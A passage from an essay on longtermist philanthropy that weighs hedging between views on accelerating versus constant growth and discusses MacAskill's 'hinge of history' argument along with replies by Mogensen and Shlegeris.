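Jc_Mourrat therefore proposes a "hedging" rule, under which Clara divides her money between Alice and Bob in proportion to how likely each is to be right and lets them spend it as they think best. She should use her judgement to choose a point between this rule and maximizing expected value, staying closer to hedging when switching is expensive.

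In the example, the rule gives 20 per cent of the money to the accelerating view. Suppose that the whole budget could cut risk by one point on either view, and that half the budget would achieve half as much. Spending everything on the accelerating view is then worth 0.2, compared with 0.046 for the split. The split would be justified only if avoiding the costs of switching were worth more than three-quarters of the total benefit.

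In practice, the first million dollars spent on a problem often does more good than the hundredth. If each doubling of spending brings the same reduction in risk, the best split gives each view a share proportional to its credence times the value of the future it predicts. In the example, the accelerating view gets 96 per cent. If the two futures were equally valuable, it would get 20 per cent, which is the credence in that view, so splitting by credence alone is reasonable in that case.

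A reader replied that people who try to do good already tend to support several approaches when nobody can tell which is best, so the dispute is whether growth projects are promising enough to include. A second reader thought that most effort should go to specific existential risks, but that some people should keep checking whether this is right. This reader also doubted that health charities are the best way to speed up long-run growth, since donors chose them for their short-term benefits. Research in a fast-moving field might do much more.

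### Does modesty favour the straight line?

Part of the historical record supports each view, so modesty about history doesn't clearly favour constant growth. MacAskill once defended another kind of modesty, about one's own reasoning. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), an earlier version of his argument, he recommended expecting past trends to continue and doubting that the present is special.

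MacAskill has since changed his mind. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says he had been comparing two ways of forecasting since 2017. One projects broad trends forward, such as the stable pace of progress over the last hundred years. The other looks for underlying trends, which may imply that the broad ones won't continue. Early in 2020, for example, anyone who took the exponential spread of the coronavirus seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change. He thinks the second approach did better on the pandemic, vaccines, solar power and AI.

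This is useful but limited evidence. He admits the comparison was informal, and he may remember its successes better than its failures. The AI forecasts were about what the systems could do, not whether world output would accelerate. He also acknowledges that most superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) don't share his current views.

Even a very modest person wouldn't put the chance of acceleration at zero. If the credence in the example falls from 20 per cent to 2, the accelerating view still contributes about twice as much as the constant view to the expected value of cutting the risk by one percentage point. Modesty about growth therefore changes the conclusion only if it comes with modesty about the value of the accelerating future.

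### Are we living at an unusually influential time?

The fourth premise raises the larger question of whether people who want to help the distant future should spend their money now or invest it for their successors to spend. At a real return of 5 per cent, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. MacAskill therefore measures how influential a time is by how much good people can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it.

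The philosopher Derek Parfit called the present "the hinge of history". MacAskill gives two reasons to believe this. Humanity may be passing through a brief period of unusual danger, or it may soon invent a technology, most likely AI, that lets whoever controls it fix civilisation's values permanently. He still doubts that we are among the most influential people ever. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, the chance is one in a hundred million. Raising even that chance to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Statisticians call evidence "decisive" when this ratio is 100.

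He also finds the claim suspicious. If a supposedly shuffled pack of cards comes out in perfect order, one suspects that nobody really shuffled it. One similarly suspects a chain of reasoning that leads someone to conclude that they live at the most important moment in history.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that these odds assume humanity will survive, while those who call the present critical worry that it won't. The right starting probability is the average of 1/N over all possible numbers of people N, not 1 divided by the average of N. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, the probability of being among the million most influential is at least 1 in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lower figure, which makes the claim much less outlandish, though still unlikely.

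Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, argues that the main surprise is how early we are. If humanity has a long future, we are among the first hundred billion or so of a vast number of people. It would be only about ten times as surprising to live in the most influential century as well. There is reason to expect early people to matter, since a small population on one planet is easier to wipe out than a civilisation spread over many stars. Shlegeris adds that MacAskill's reasoning would also count against investing for the distant future, since early people who could do so successfully would be extraordinarily influential too.

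MacAskill's second argument is that influence has grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches and werewolves, accepted slavery, and knew nothing of most threats to humanity, so we should prefer that such a person had saved money for us. People in 2200 may think the same about us. Mogensen objects that this record covers only what people could do by spending, while the choice is between spending and investing. If the value of both rose equally, the record gives no reason to wait.

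MacAskill thinks the best argument that we live at an unusually influential time is that today's fast growth cannot last, an argument he credits to Hanson. If dangerous or decisive inventions can appear at any point in technological progress, people are more likely to meet one while progress is fast. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, we should give at least a 10 per cent chance to living in the most influential 10,000 years. MacAskill cautions that the argument doesn't favour this century over the next few dozen, and that rapid change makes long-term plans harder to carry out.

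His first caution applies mainly to the straight-line view. Growth of 2 per cent could last for about 8,000 years before it reached the limits that Karnofsky describes, so this century would be one of about 80 fast ones. If growth accelerates, most of the remaining inventions could arrive within a century or two. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill now makes a similar argument about AI alone. Investment is taking AI from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so he expects unusually rapid progress towards AGI over the next five to ten years.

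Someone can act on this without believing that the present is the most influential time of all. Even in 2019, MacAskill thought that a 0.1 per cent chance of it might justify significant spending on what would be best if it were true. The two views also differ in how much harm waiting does. If growth stays near 2 per cent, a fund that has waited 50 years can still be useful, although a yearly existential risk of 0.1 per cent would leave an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe before a 200-year fund paid out. If growth accelerates within 50 years, money saved for later may arrive after the decisions it was meant to influence. That favours starting now on work that matters if growth accelerates, and leaving more of the work that matters if growth stays constant for later, unless the danger under constant growth is already high.
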